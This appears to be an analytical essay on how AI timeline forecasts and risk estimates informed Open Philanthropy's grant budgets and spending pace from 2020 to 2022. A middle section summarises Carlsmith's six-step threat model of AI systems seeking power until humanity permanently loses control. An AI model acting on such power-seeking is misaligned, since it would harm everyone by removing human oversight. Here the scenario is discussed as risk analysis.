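Repeating the calculation for every year gives the full timeline. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, summarised the 2020 result as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. These were close to her overall beliefs at the time, though she said her probabilities shifted a good deal from day to day. The weights matter a lot in the early years. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from the medium-horizon hypothesis to the short-horizon one would raise the 2035 figure in the example by more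 than 4 points.

In her post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra called the estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the graphics widely, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

Even so, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Karnofsky, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the draft was the biggest influence on his timelines apart from his trust in other people's judgement. In another post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method very useful. Rough bounds may be enough for setting priorities. A funder who learns that transformative AI is more likely than not this century, with a meaningful chance within 20 years, can rank AI highly without knowing whether the median estimate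 is 2045 or 2055.

Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2021 that moving everyone's median forecast from 2050 to 2032 "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization", in reply to a commenter who had suggested it might change little. She said the organisation was pursuing projects that could convince it of much shorter timelines. She was most interested in forecasting that could help decide how much to prioritise AI over other existential risks (risks of extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential). Biological anchors could inform that decision and how fast to spend, though critics argued in 2025 that such estimates had misdirected money. Its model has no variable for the effect of a grant, so it cannot be used to choose between a university centre and a research fellowship.

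### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years later, Cotra had much shorter timelines.

| | 2020 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Median date | about 2050 | about 2040 |

She now also gave a 15% chance by 2030, so the probability she had once attached to 2036 had moved six years closer.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered the level of capability she thought necessary. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems could then help build better ones. For example, if AI researchers needed ten more years to build an automated scientist, AI systems that sped up their work tenfold would cut that to one year. AI research also seemed easier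 to learn from quick feedback than most sciences, so she gave more weight to the short-horizon hypothesis, under which training takes less compute.

Cotra had other reasons for shortening her timelines. She expected commercial success to attract more investment in chips and algorithms than her simple trend lines allowed for. Deep learning had kept improving as developers used more computation, and some benchmark results had come sooner than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She had reasons for longer timelines too, but considered them much weaker.

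Cotra wrote that, in principle, the revision meant Open Philanthropy should give more to AI relative to causes such as biosecurity. She did not expect this to happen in practice, because even on the old estimates the organisation had wanted to spend more on AI than it could. It lacked people to find and assess grants more than it lacked money. She expected the largest practical effect to be on recruiting, where she and others who had changed their minds would show more urgency in getting people to work on AI safety or policy.

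Her account is unusually direct evidence of what a new timeline changed, and it suggests that the immediate effect on the budget for AI grants was small. But a shorter timeline also gives a funder with too few grantmakers a reason to hire more of them sooner. Any effect on grants could then appear a year or two later and look like the result of a larger staff.

### A timeline that leaves out the details of AI

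Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) was partly a check on forecasts like Cotra's. He asked what probability someone should give to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person) if they knew roughly how long people had been trying to build it and little else about the field. The answer is a prior, a starting probability to adjust for more specific evidence.

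He treated each year of research as an attempt that might succeed. Every failure lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will work:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (n + 1/f)

Here n is the number of years that have passed without success, and f is the chance of success in the first year. Davidson started counting from 1956, when AI became a research field, and chose f by looking at how long other ambitious research goals had taken. With f at 1/300 and 64 years without success by 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ (64 + 300), or about 0.27%. Over the 16 years to 2036, this adds up to about 4%.

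Counting by calendar years probably understates the chance, because the number of researchers and the amount of computation were growing quickly. Davidson got higher probabilities when he counted research effort or computation instead. His overall central estimates were 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

Davidson's report was the most direct test of Karnofsky's 2016 claim that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10%. Davidson's central figure was slightly lower, but he had deliberately left out evidence about recent progress, and general intelligence may be harder to achieve than transformative AI. His range extended well above Karnofsky's figure, but a funder who believed the low end might have ranked another cause first.

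By the spring of 2021 Open Philanthropy had estimates of about 8% and 15% for 2036, from two quite different methods. Neither estimate gave its leaders much reason to make AI a lower priority. Davidson's method is even less help than Cotra's in choosing individual grants, because it doesn't depend on how an AI system would work.

### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

A funder also needs to know how likely AI is to go badly wrong. If advanced AI were almost certain to be safe, its early arrival would be a poor reason to fund safety research. Carlsmith addressed this question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger, lists the report among Open Philanthropy's 2021 worldview investigations.

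Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. He broke the route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six happen.

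| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
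| This grows until humanity has permanently lost almost all its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate steps.

The answer is very sensitive to small differences in judgement. Someone who gives each of six steps a 60% chance gets an overall probability of just under 5%, while someone who gives each 80% gets about 26%. People who hesitate to give high probabilities may therefore end up with a result that is too low, even if each answer seems reasonable. The method also counts only catastrophes that follow this path.

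For a funder, the total indicates how much there is to gain from safety work. If a hypothetical research programme made safe systems slightly easier to build and lowered the third figure from 40% to 38%, the total would fall from 5.14% to 4.88%, about a quarter of a percentage point. If the risk began at 10%, the same proportional improvement would remove half a percentage point. Carlsmith's revision therefore roughly doubled the value of such a programme, provided its cost and proportional effect stayed the same.

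A funder cannot tell from the multiplication which step to work on. Cutting any of the six probabilities by a twentieth cuts the total by a twentieth, whether the funder pays for technical research that affects the third step or policies that weaken the incentives in the second. To choose between them, a grantmaker needs to know how much each improvement would cost and whether anyone can carry it out. Carlsmith did not estimate this, although his description of the steps shows where to look for projects.

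### How long takeoff might last

Davidson examined the speed of the transition in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His best guess was that training AI that could automate all cognitive tasks would take about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that training AI that could readily automate 20% of those tasks would take about one ten-thousandth as much.

The length of takeoff depends on how fast developers cross this gap. They can spend more on training, buy better chips or improve their algorithms. If these together increased the effective amount of computation tenfold every two years, a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years to cross. But in Davidson's model, AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms as it automates more work, and it attracts more investment as it becomes more useful. If this feedback cut the average time for a tenfold increase to nine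 months, takeoff would last three years.

Davidson estimated about a 25% chance that takeoff would take less than one year, about a 50% chance that it would take less than three, and about an 80% chance that it would take less than ten.

This estimate affects when a funder's projects need to be ready. Open Philanthropy's early grants to the Berkeley centre and CSET each ran for five years. Under this estimate, a five-year grant awarded when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks would probably still be running when AI could automate all of them. New research centres and training programmes would need to start well before that point, even if the danger still looked remote. A takeoff of ten years or more would leave time to see what went wrong and fund a response.

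In her 2022 update, Cotra considered whether limited AI systems could do a great deal of safety research in the last few months or year before more dangerous systems arrived. If they could, a funder might want to keep a large reserve for that period, even if it expected a short takeoff. A funder can use Davidson's estimate to judge how long that period would be, but how much to hold back depends on how useful those systems would be for safety research and whether the funder could pay for their work quickly enough.

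## 2021: The "most important century" series

In mid-2021, Open Philanthropy's reasoning about AI was spread across hundreds of pages of technical reports. Karnofsky tried to join them into one argument in a series on his blog, Cold Takes. He had just begun to share the post of chief executive with Berger, and he oversaw the longtermist portfolio, which made him responsible for the AI grants. The roadmap, Karnofsky (2021), *"Most important century" series*, appeared on 30 June, and about a dozen posts followed.

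Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, which collects the posts, defines the claim in two parts. During this century, people may develop technologies that end humanity's time as the main force in world events. Whatever takes over may then build stable civilisations across the galaxy that last for billions of years. It could perhaps be AI with its own goals or "digital people" (conscious simulations of human minds). Karnofsky thought it very unclear whether this would be good or bad. He cared about it because many outcomes were possible and people alive now might affect which one occurred.

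### Why this century might be unusual

Karnofsky began by arguing that if humanity's descendants ever spread through the galaxy, people today live near the very start of that process. This holds even if it takes 100,000 years, which is too short to see on a timeline of billions of years. The alternative is that it will never happen, and he thought this a strange thing to be sure of so soon after the first computers and spacecraft.

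He then turned to economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, which feels normal to anyone alive but is very fast by historical standards. This can't continue indefinitely, because at 2% a year the economy would be more than 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years, and the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms to support that. Growth must therefore eventually slow down, speed up until it hits a limit, or end in collapse.

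Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series* uses a feedback loop to explain how growth could speed up. For most of history, more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more food. Suppose eight people with eight units of food have one idea each, and each idea raises production by half. They end up with 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units, enough to feed 205 people, who then have 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when families began using extra wealth to live better instead of having more children.

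AI could restore this feedback loop. Karnofsky imagined a system that automates everything people do to advance science and technology, and called it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). A company with more money could run more copies of PASTA, the copies would have more ideas, and the ideas would bring in more money. Progress that might otherwise take thousands of years could then take a decade or less. If the systems had the wrong goals, people would have very little time to notice and respond.

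### Where the probabilities came from

The argument so far gives no date. For that, Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, combined a survey of AI researchers with Open Philanthropy's reports.

| Evidence | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors, as Karnofsky read them | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
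| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| **Karnofsky's own forecast** | **more than 10%** | **about 50%** | **about two thirds** |

He used three other studies mainly to answer objections. Roodman's model of economic history, projected forward, implied explosive growth sometime between 2043 and 2065. Davidson's study of growth found no good economic reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. Muehlhauser's history of AI predictions suggested that experts had been far too optimistic mainly between 1956 and 1973, so past hype was a weak reason to discount new forecasts.

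In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky described Davidson's probabilities as "not much lower" than his own. That is fair for 2036, but his figures for 2060 and 2100 are more than three times Davidson's. For those later dates he relied on the survey and Cotra's report, though he thought the surveyed researchers weren't thinking very hard about the question. Slightly different wording of the survey question had also produced much later dates. Most of the forecast therefore rests on Cotra's report, whose weights are largely subjective.

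*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, which a team wrote for a contest in finding flaws, found Karnofsky's numbers reasonable given the reports he summarised. It mostly checked whether his summaries were fair. It also concluded that credible experts had reviewed all the reports except Roodman's model and Muehlhauser's history, two exceptions Karnofsky named himself.

Transformative AI alone would not make this the most important century. Karnofsky gave at least a 50% chance that, if it arrived, humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and at least a 50% chance that, if that happened, their successors could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the lowest values gives 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 17%. His stated range for the claim "in one sense or another" was 15–30%.

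### The objection that it is too strange

Karnofsky wrote that the strangeness of the conclusion was probably the biggest reason he had doubted it for years, and he tried to turn this feeling into a number. If humanity has existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries and will last about as long again, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million. The philosopher William MacAskill had argued along similar lines in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*

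Karnofsky replied that this century is not a random pick. Human civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and explored the solar system. If it has a 10% chance of starting to settle the galaxy within the next 100 centuries, the chance of it starting in any given one of them is about 1 in 1,000. He admitted that this figure was still about 100 times lower than his own estimate.

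To close the gap, he pointed out that the world economy had grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that AI research was less than a century old. He didn't estimate how much each fact should count. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 15% means multiplying the odds by about 175, which is a large increase to base on general facts about history. A reader not already persuaded by the AI forecasts could reasonably settle on a probability well below 15%.

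### Acting without expert agreement

No field of experts studied when transformative AI would arrive, so there was no expert consensus to support or contradict Karnofsky's claims. He agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but he thought waiting for a mature field would be a mistake, for three reasons.

Karnofsky argued that transformative AI might arrive before there was an established field of experts on it. He compared the situation to the early weeks of COVID-19, when the best available information pointed to something large that institutions were not used to handling. He also thought publicizing the argument was the best way to find any fatal flaw in it. Open Philanthropy had first tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but its staff couldn't state the argument precisely enough for anyone to refute it, so they wrote the reports and paid outside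 experts to review them. After this process, he believed the hypothesis more strongly than before. He also argued that people who always wait for consensus can never be among the first to act on something important, and he was willing to risk some self-delusion to avoid that.

His acknowledgements show why the risk was real. He credited Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano with a huge amount of his thinking. Amodei was also one of the friends behind the 2016 estimate of 10%, so the series was partly a longer, better documented version of what the same circle already believed.

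### Objections from readers

Several readers disliked the word "important". One pointed out that AI could be as big as the industrial revolution and still be followed by several equally large changes in later centuries. Karnofsky answered that automated science might fit many centuries of change into this one. He conceded that the literal claim was substantially less likely than transformative AI itself, but kept the phrase because milder phrases didn't convey how much he thought was at stake. A commenter on *The Most Important Century*, an animated version of the series, asked whether anyone would choose differently if this were only the 17th most important century. A funder probably wouldn't, because the case for AI grants depends on the stakes being very large and depends little on how the century ranks.

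A more damaging criticism was that economic growth had slowed. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s but only about 3% by 2021, even though it had doubled three times in between. In earlier history, three doublings had generally brought faster growth. The critic added that new insights per person were declining and that improvements in computer hardware were slowing. Karnofsky agreed that the slowdown mattered and said the growth models in the reports already allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. Without any evidence specific to AI, he would have put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5–10%. He relied on forecasts about AI for any higher estimate, because economic history persuaded him only that an explosion was possible.

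Karnofsky published two weaknesses in his argument. He had not said enough about how fully research must be automated, which matters because any step that still needs people could hold back the rest. He had also said too little about "lock-in", the idea that whoever controls the transition could fix a society's values for billions of years. Without lock-in, later generations could correct this century's mistakes, and the second half of his claim would be much weaker.

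### Questions that could release money

The series ended with a "call to vigilance". Karnofsky asked readers to take actions that looked good under many assumptions and otherwise to prepare to help later. He hesitated to ask for more because the obvious strategies conflict. *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Karnofsky, 2021) contrasts a "caution" view with a "competition" view, in which the main worry is that people with bad values will gain power by developing AI first. Which view deserves more weight depends largely on how hard it is to align AI systems with human values.

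In February 2022, Karnofsky turned this uncertainty into a research agenda, *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (Karnofsky 2022). He argued that a shortage of good research was limiting how much money funders could spend well. If alignment is very hard, he thought, funders could spend large sums persuading people of this and getting developers to cooperate. If it is fairly easy, they could pay to speed up AI development in the countries or companies most likely to use it wisely. A funder who misjudges how hard alignment is could therefore make things worse.

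He asked what result in alignment research would justify a $1 billion prize, what AI companies should do as they approach transformative AI, and how fast takeoff is likely to be. He also asked how longtermist funders should invest their savings. These funders held tens of billions of dollars, so an extra percentage point of return each year could be worth more than $1 billion over a decade.

Karnofsky guessed that organisations employed fewer than 20 people full-time on questions like these. He hoped only to "explore the possibility" of Open Philanthropy grants or prizes. 80,000 Hours' *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline* directed readers to the list, and at least one reader began a series of posts on whether interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models) fitted one of the questions. But a commenter who was considering grants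 for such work had met many people who supported the idea and few who had put in substantial effort themselves.

### What the series did to funding

Open Philanthropy's documents link the series to its research much more clearly than to its budget. In their review of 2021, Karnofsky and Berger listed it under "other published work" and wrote that it incorporated much of the organisation's research. They put the list of questions under worldview investigations. They planned to roughly double their grant recommendations in 2022, but didn't cite the series as a reason or link any specific funding to it. The clearest increase they reported for 2021 was in global health, where support for GiveWell's recommendations rose from $100 million to $300 million.

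The Century Fellowship is the grant programme that sounds closest to the series. According to Open Philanthropy's *The Century Fellowship*, it gave people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years to work on challenges "this century" that could affect the long-term future. Suggested projects included research on how to make the future go better. But the description doesn't mention Karnofsky's posts, and the similar wording could simply reflect a shared outlook.

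Staff may have found the series useful as a common account of why their work mattered, but they already had the reports and could talk to the people who wrote them. In August 2022 Bergal and Zabel, who ran Open Philanthropy's funding for student groups, gave "potentially short timelines" as one reason cost-effectiveness was not always the best way to think about that funding. This connects beliefs about timelines to grants, but Bergal and Zabel could have formed those beliefs without reading the series.

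There is much better evidence that the series explained decisions Open Philanthropy had already made. Karnofsky said in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, that the longtermist team was making "very large decisions about large amounts of money and talent" based on this hypothesis. He said the reasoning had existed only in conversations, on whiteboards and in scattered documents, and it was driving him "crazy" that he could not point anyone to a written version. This account is in some tension with his statement in *AI Timelines* that he and his colleagues had wanted to look for fatal flaws "before acting on it too much", since by 2021 they had already committed at least $100 million to AI work.

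Karnofsky also wanted to recruit. In the interview he said that the work was being held back because so few people saw the world as his team did. The series reached a wider public, including through a New York Times podcast, *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*. He also discussed it on 80,000 Hours, a friendlier outlet. The outlet's *Holden Karnofsky's four part playbook for dealing with AI* disclosed in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was its largest financial supporter.

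In 2022 the Future Fund, another funder of work on the long-run future, offered $200,000 for any new analysis that became the standard reference on certain questions about AI. It named the series among past works that would have qualified. Later that year, *Announcing the Most Important Century Writing Prize* offered $500 for essays that criticised or extended the series. The prizes show that people in the field took the argument seriously, but not that it brought in new donors.

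Survey data on what drew people into the field don't settle the matter either. Bergal and Zabel reported that people working on the projects Open Philanthropy valued most gave effective altruism groups 6–7% of the credit they assigned to all sources connected with the movement, including about 4–5% for student groups. Respondents could also credit written work, but Bergal and Zabel gave no figure for Karnofsky's series. If their figures came from a survey of this kind whose results Open Philanthropy published in 2021, many respondents may have answered before the series existed.

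## 2020–2022: How fast to spend, and the cut after the market fall

By 2020, Good Ventures had more money for work on catastrophic risks than Open Philanthropy's grantmakers could find good uses for. Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give away nearly all of their wealth during their lifetimes, so their advisers had to decide how much to recommend each year and how much to leave invested. In principle, the best split depends heavily on when transformative AI will arrive.

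### Why timelines affect the spending pace

Saved money earns a return, but it may come too late to prevent an AI catastrophe. Suppose a funder can spend a dollar now or save it for a year. Let r be the return on investments, h the chance that transformative AI arrives during the year, and g the share of a dollar's usefulness that disappears over the year, perhaps because other donors take the best opportunities. On average, the saved dollar does (1 + r) × (1 − h) × (1 − g) times as much good as a dollar spent today. If the three rates are small, the funder should spend now when

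h + g > r

and save when r is larger.

For example, if h is the same every year, a median of T years means that h is about 0.693 ÷ T, which is 2.3% a year for a 30-year median and 6.9% for a 10-year median. If investments return 5% and g is zero, $100 saved grows to $105 after a year. Allowing for the chance that it comes too late, that $105 is worth about $102.60 with the 30-year median and $97.80 with the 10-year one, so the funder should save in the first case and spend in the second. Saving and spending are equally good at a median of about 14 years, or about 23 years if opportunities also get 2% worse each year.

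In real timelines, h isn't constant. Cotra's 2020 estimate of a 15% chance by 2036 averages about 1% a year, and her 2022 estimate of 35% averages about 3%. Both are below 5%, so by this rule even her much shorter 2022 timeline was a reason to hurry only if opportunities were also getting worse by about 2% a year.

A funder who followed the rule literally would spend either everything or nothing. Spending an amount in between is better because returns diminish, with the first million dollars in a year buying more than the hundredth. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy treats returns as logarithmic by default, meaning each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. In the simplest model with logarithmic returns every year, the best policy is to spend a share h of the remaining capital each year. A funder with $1 billion would start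 at $23 million a year with the 30-year median and $69 million with the 10-year one. The return on investments does not affect this share, because a higher return makes saving more rewarding but also makes the funder richer, and these effects cancel.

Opportunities can also improve as a field grows, which makes g negative. Cotra expected the best opportunities to spend money on AI risk to come roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. Earlier, people would know less about the problem and there would be fewer of them to fund. Later, so much other money might be available that Open Philanthropy's would matter less. If the median estimate for transformative AI is 2050, this period would begin in about 2040, and if it is 2040, in about 2030. But a funder can't just wait until then, because early grants help the field grow.

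If progress in AI raises the price of technology shares, a funder who owns them will be richest when transformative AI is close. This is a reason to save more than the simple rule suggests, although money gained only a year before transformative AI arrives would be hard to spend well.

### Cotra's search for the last dollar

Open Philanthropy tried to avoid predicting all of this by estimating the value of its last dollar, which it used as a benchmark for whether to spend or save. Cotra worked on this estimate for the longtermist portfolio and described it in an early 2021 interview.

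Cotra began by looking for a longtermist counterpart to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. Its recipients are roughly 100 times poorer than the average American, so a dollar does roughly 100 times as much good for them. There are also enough of them that Open Philanthropy could give away its whole fortune this way without returns falling much. Cotra wanted a way to reduce existential risk that could use a similar amount of money. She did not think AI work could, because the field was small and most of the work was thinking, which is cheap.

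Cotra chose research that would speed up the response to new diseases. At the time, developing a vaccine or antiviral drug and starting to distribute it took several months to a year. She thought heavy spending on broad vaccines, stockpiles and rapid detection might cut this to a month or a few weeks. She assumed the world would eventually get this ability anyway, so the money would only bring it forward, say from 2041 to 2040. The benefit was then avoiding a share of one year's existential risk from pandemics.

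Cotra's estimate came to about $200 trillion per "world saved", which meant that $10 billion would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in 20,000. She considered this quite good, since $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's economic output. She meant the figure to be conservative and thought that work on AI risk was currently more cost-effective.

Cotra's estimate of how much good the last dollar would do did not change how much Open Philanthropy spent. Its longtermist staff were already funding almost everything they found that seemed good enough, and a better estimate would not have helped them find more grantees. Cotra mainly wanted to check whether the longtermist portfolio could make reasonable use of all the money if it ever received it, so her estimate mattered more for how to divide the capital than for how fast to spend it.

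Ajeya Cotra then started a second estimate, centred on AI and based on ten imagined projects that would each take a tenth of the money. In her public question session that February, she said she was working out how much risk the last longtermist dollar could remove. When a reader asked what she would do with $10 billion, she said there weren't $10 billion worth of opportunities she would be excited to support at the time, but she expected more and better ones later.

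This second estimate does not seem to have given grantmakers a number they could use. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, wrote that the ideal way to set the funding bar would be to compare the value per dollar of present and future grants. He had tried this and seen others try, but never trusted the results enough to prefer them to informal judgement. He thought that doing it well would take far more time, and that his staff should spend that time finding and assessing grants.

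### Why global health was easier

Open Philanthropy had more success with global health. Peter Favaloro and Saarthak Gupta built a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, to find the best amount to spend each year. The main inputs Karnofsky listed in his review of 2020 included how quickly opportunities get worse as annual spending rises and as the world improves, how fast other donors increase their giving, and the expected return on assets. He did not list AI timelines among them.

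Open Philanthropy used the model in deciding to give $100 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2020. It also took into account GiveWell's advice to increase funding gradually, because GiveWell expected to find better opportunities in the coming years. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) reports that by July 2022 the model's suggested spending rate was about 8–10% of the remaining global health money each year.

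Favaloro and Gupta had much better evidence than Cotra because GiveWell had studied global health charities for more than a decade. A charity that distributes mosquito nets in one country can also often do the same in another at a similar cost. Nobody had comparable evidence about what an AI safety grant would achieve in 2035.

### A model for AI safety spending

Cook and Corlouer, two researchers outside Open Philanthropy, published a detailed model of how fast to spend on AI risk in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). They concluded that funders should probably spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%.

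They imagined a single funder who buys two things: safety research, and influence over the companies and governments that shape AI. The funder's money changes according to

change in money = return on investments − spending on research − spending on influence

Spending adds to the stocks of research and influence with steeply diminishing returns. In Cook and Corlouer's main estimates, doubling the annual research budget produces only 23% more research that year. Both stocks lose value over time, and influence loses half its value in less than three years. Together they determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness increases, the chance of a good outcome rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over all the possible arrival dates of artificial general intelligence.

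The table gives the average share of capital that the best plans spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| How hard it is to make AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | 5–6.5% |

Timelines make the most difference when safety is hard. With little time left, the funder's only chance is to spend quickly enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but with more time it does better to save until it can afford to get there. In the medium case, the best plan scored about 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year if the median was 2030, but only 12% better if it was 2050.

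The direction of these results is more credible than the percentages. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". It leaves out research funded by anyone else, which he and Corlouer considered probably its biggest weakness. A commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* noticed that spending peaked after the most likely AGI arrival date and wondered whether this counted against the whole model. Philip Trammell, an economist who studies the timing of philanthropy, found an error in how the model handled money saved for a last-minute rush, though Cook replied that the main results assumed no such spending.

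*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used a simpler model, in which the best spending rate never went above 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. One likely reason for the large difference from Cook and Corlouer's results is that the simpler model assigns value to money left over at the end, while theirs assigns it none. A funder who consulted both models in 2022 would have learned that shorter timelines are a reason to spend faster, but not whether to spend 5% or 30% a year.

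For their starting capital, Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion held by donors connected with effective altruism and assumed that at least $4 billion of it would go to AI risk. More than half of the total, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They published on 24 October 2022, and FTX collapsed the next month. They had already tested the effect of halving the money, which lowered their measure of success from 0.317 to 0.219.

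### The growth plan and the fall in assets

Open Philanthropy had meanwhile planned to spend much faster. Besides the doubling planned for 2022, Karnofsky and Berger aimed to recommend about $1.2 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2021. They planned to hire more than 30 people in 2022 and over 100 within four years.

Much of the growth was for global health. Open Philanthropy (2021) tentatively planned $500 million for GiveWell's recommendations in each of 2022 and 2023, subject to changes in its assets or funding bar. Axios' *Philanthropy in the age of crypto* (2021) attributed the expected growth largely to the rise in Moskovitz's wealth, much of it in Facebook and Asana shares.

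Then the stock market fell, and by July 2022 the available assets were down about 40% from the end of 2021. By the end of 2022 they had lost almost half their value. Berger and Favaloro cut the planned funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $500 million to $350 million.

They explained why a poorer funder should cut some causes more than others. If a funder ranked every grant for the next 50 years by cost-effectiveness and paid for them from the top down until the money ran out, the last grant it paid for would set the bar. A funder with less money would therefore have a higher bar. In their example, the first $10 million for mosquito nets scores 1,100 and the next $10 million scores 1,000, because the charity can expand to a new area that is almost as good. The first $10 million for malaria research scores 2,000 but the next only 500, because there aren't enough specialists to hire.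 If the bar rises from 950 to 1,050, the second $10 million for nets no longer qualifies, but research still gets its first $10 million, as it did before.

Berger later wrote that grants to reduce catastrophic risks were more like the research in this example, with some far above the bar and some far below it. A fall in the stock market should therefore hurt AI grants less than grants to GiveWell's charities.

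| Year | Total recommended | Part for GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over $200 million | $100 million |
| 2021 | over $400 million | $300 million |
| 2022, as planned | about $800 million | $500 million |
| 2022, actual | over $650 million | $350 million |

In these rounded figures, the shortfall against the 2022 plan is at most $150 million, the amount Open Philanthropy cut from its planned allocation to GiveWell's charities. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger (2023) reported that longtermist grantmaking had expanded significantly in 2022. He attributed the change of plan to the market and no longer set a definite target for 2024 or 2025.

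### FTX and the higher bar

The collapse of FTX affected the AI grants more directly. Bankman-Fried's money had paid for the Future Fund, which supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Many of the fund's grantees now needed another donor, and Good Ventures had much less to give.

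In November 2022 Karnofsky paused most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI. He made exceptions for urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet a higher bar. Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money. The pause ended around the end of December.

To set the new bar, Karnofsky and his team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, and some made by funders connected to FTX. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They then divided the list into tiers and added up what each possible cut-off would cost. Staff could now fund anything at least as good as tier 4, and tier 5 grants under certain conditions, such as when a grant didn't take long to investigate. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's recent longtermist spending would have met a tier 4 bar,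 and about 70% a tier 5 bar. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have met the new bar.

Even so, he expected longtermist funding to stay level or rise over the coming years, rather than fall by 45%, because so many good projects now had no funder.

The purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, shows how much the earlier bar for grants had depended on FTX's promises. Open Philanthropy agreed to fund the purchase when those promises made money seem plentiful. Berger wrote that the grant would not have met the later bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell the building.

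To choose an annual budget, Karnofsky calculated how much spending would use up the longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. At a 5% return, a funder can spend about 8% of its initial capital a year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50 years. He didn't think this difference was huge. He wanted a level of spending that could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace, which implies about 4% of capital a year at first.

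The difference is much larger if transformative AI arrives in the meantime. Cotra's new median of about 2040 was 18 years away. By then, a funder following the 20-year plan would have about 15% of its initial capital left, while one following the 50-year plan would have about 87%, and most of that money would have come too late to prevent anything. Karnofsky's explanation of the budget doesn't mention when transformative AI might arrive.

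### What set the pace

The market fall is the best-documented cause of the change in pace. Berger and Favaloro cited it when they cut the GiveWell allocation, and Karnofsky cited it, along with FTX and the growth of the field, when he raised the longtermist bar. Berger estimated that the loss of the Future Fund had more than halved the money he expected Open Philanthropy and other donors to spend on catastrophic risks. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar would then do more than twice as much good.

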